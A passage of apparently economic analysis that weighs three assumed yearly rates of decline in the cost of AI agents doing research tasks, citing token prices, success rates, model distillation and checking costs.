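An estimate of a threefold fall each year would be too low for work that models have only just begun to do. If an agent's success rate on a type of analysis rose from 5% to 50% in two years, the cost per success would fall tenfold even with no change in token use or prices. The estimate would be too high if token prices stayed flat, as Zhu found for early 2026, and newer models continued to generate as many tokens as older ones on hard scientific problems.

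The rate of 10 times a year is in line with several of the benchmark estimates, but it depends on cheap models taking over work that once needed expensive ones. That is much easier to show for multiple-choice science questions than for a week-long project. Epoch AI expects that models below some size can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. It adds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. If research continues to need the leading model, buyers save only when leading models get cheaper, and Fable 5.1 cost more per task than its predecessor.

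A rate of 50 times a year is the least plausible for research. It comes from token prices alone, so it would be right only if agents didn't use more tokens per task. It would also have to continue for two years, but Roodman and Bye found that rapid declines slow down. If the rate of decline in the cost of a newly possible task slowed steadily from 75 times a year to 4.7 times over two years, the cost would fall about 350-fold. That would turn $10 into 3 cents, compared with 0.4 cents at a constant 50 times a year.

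The difference between these rates soon stops mattering for a research budget. After two years, inference costs under the two rates differ by a factor of almost 280, but total costs, including checking, differ by only 9%.
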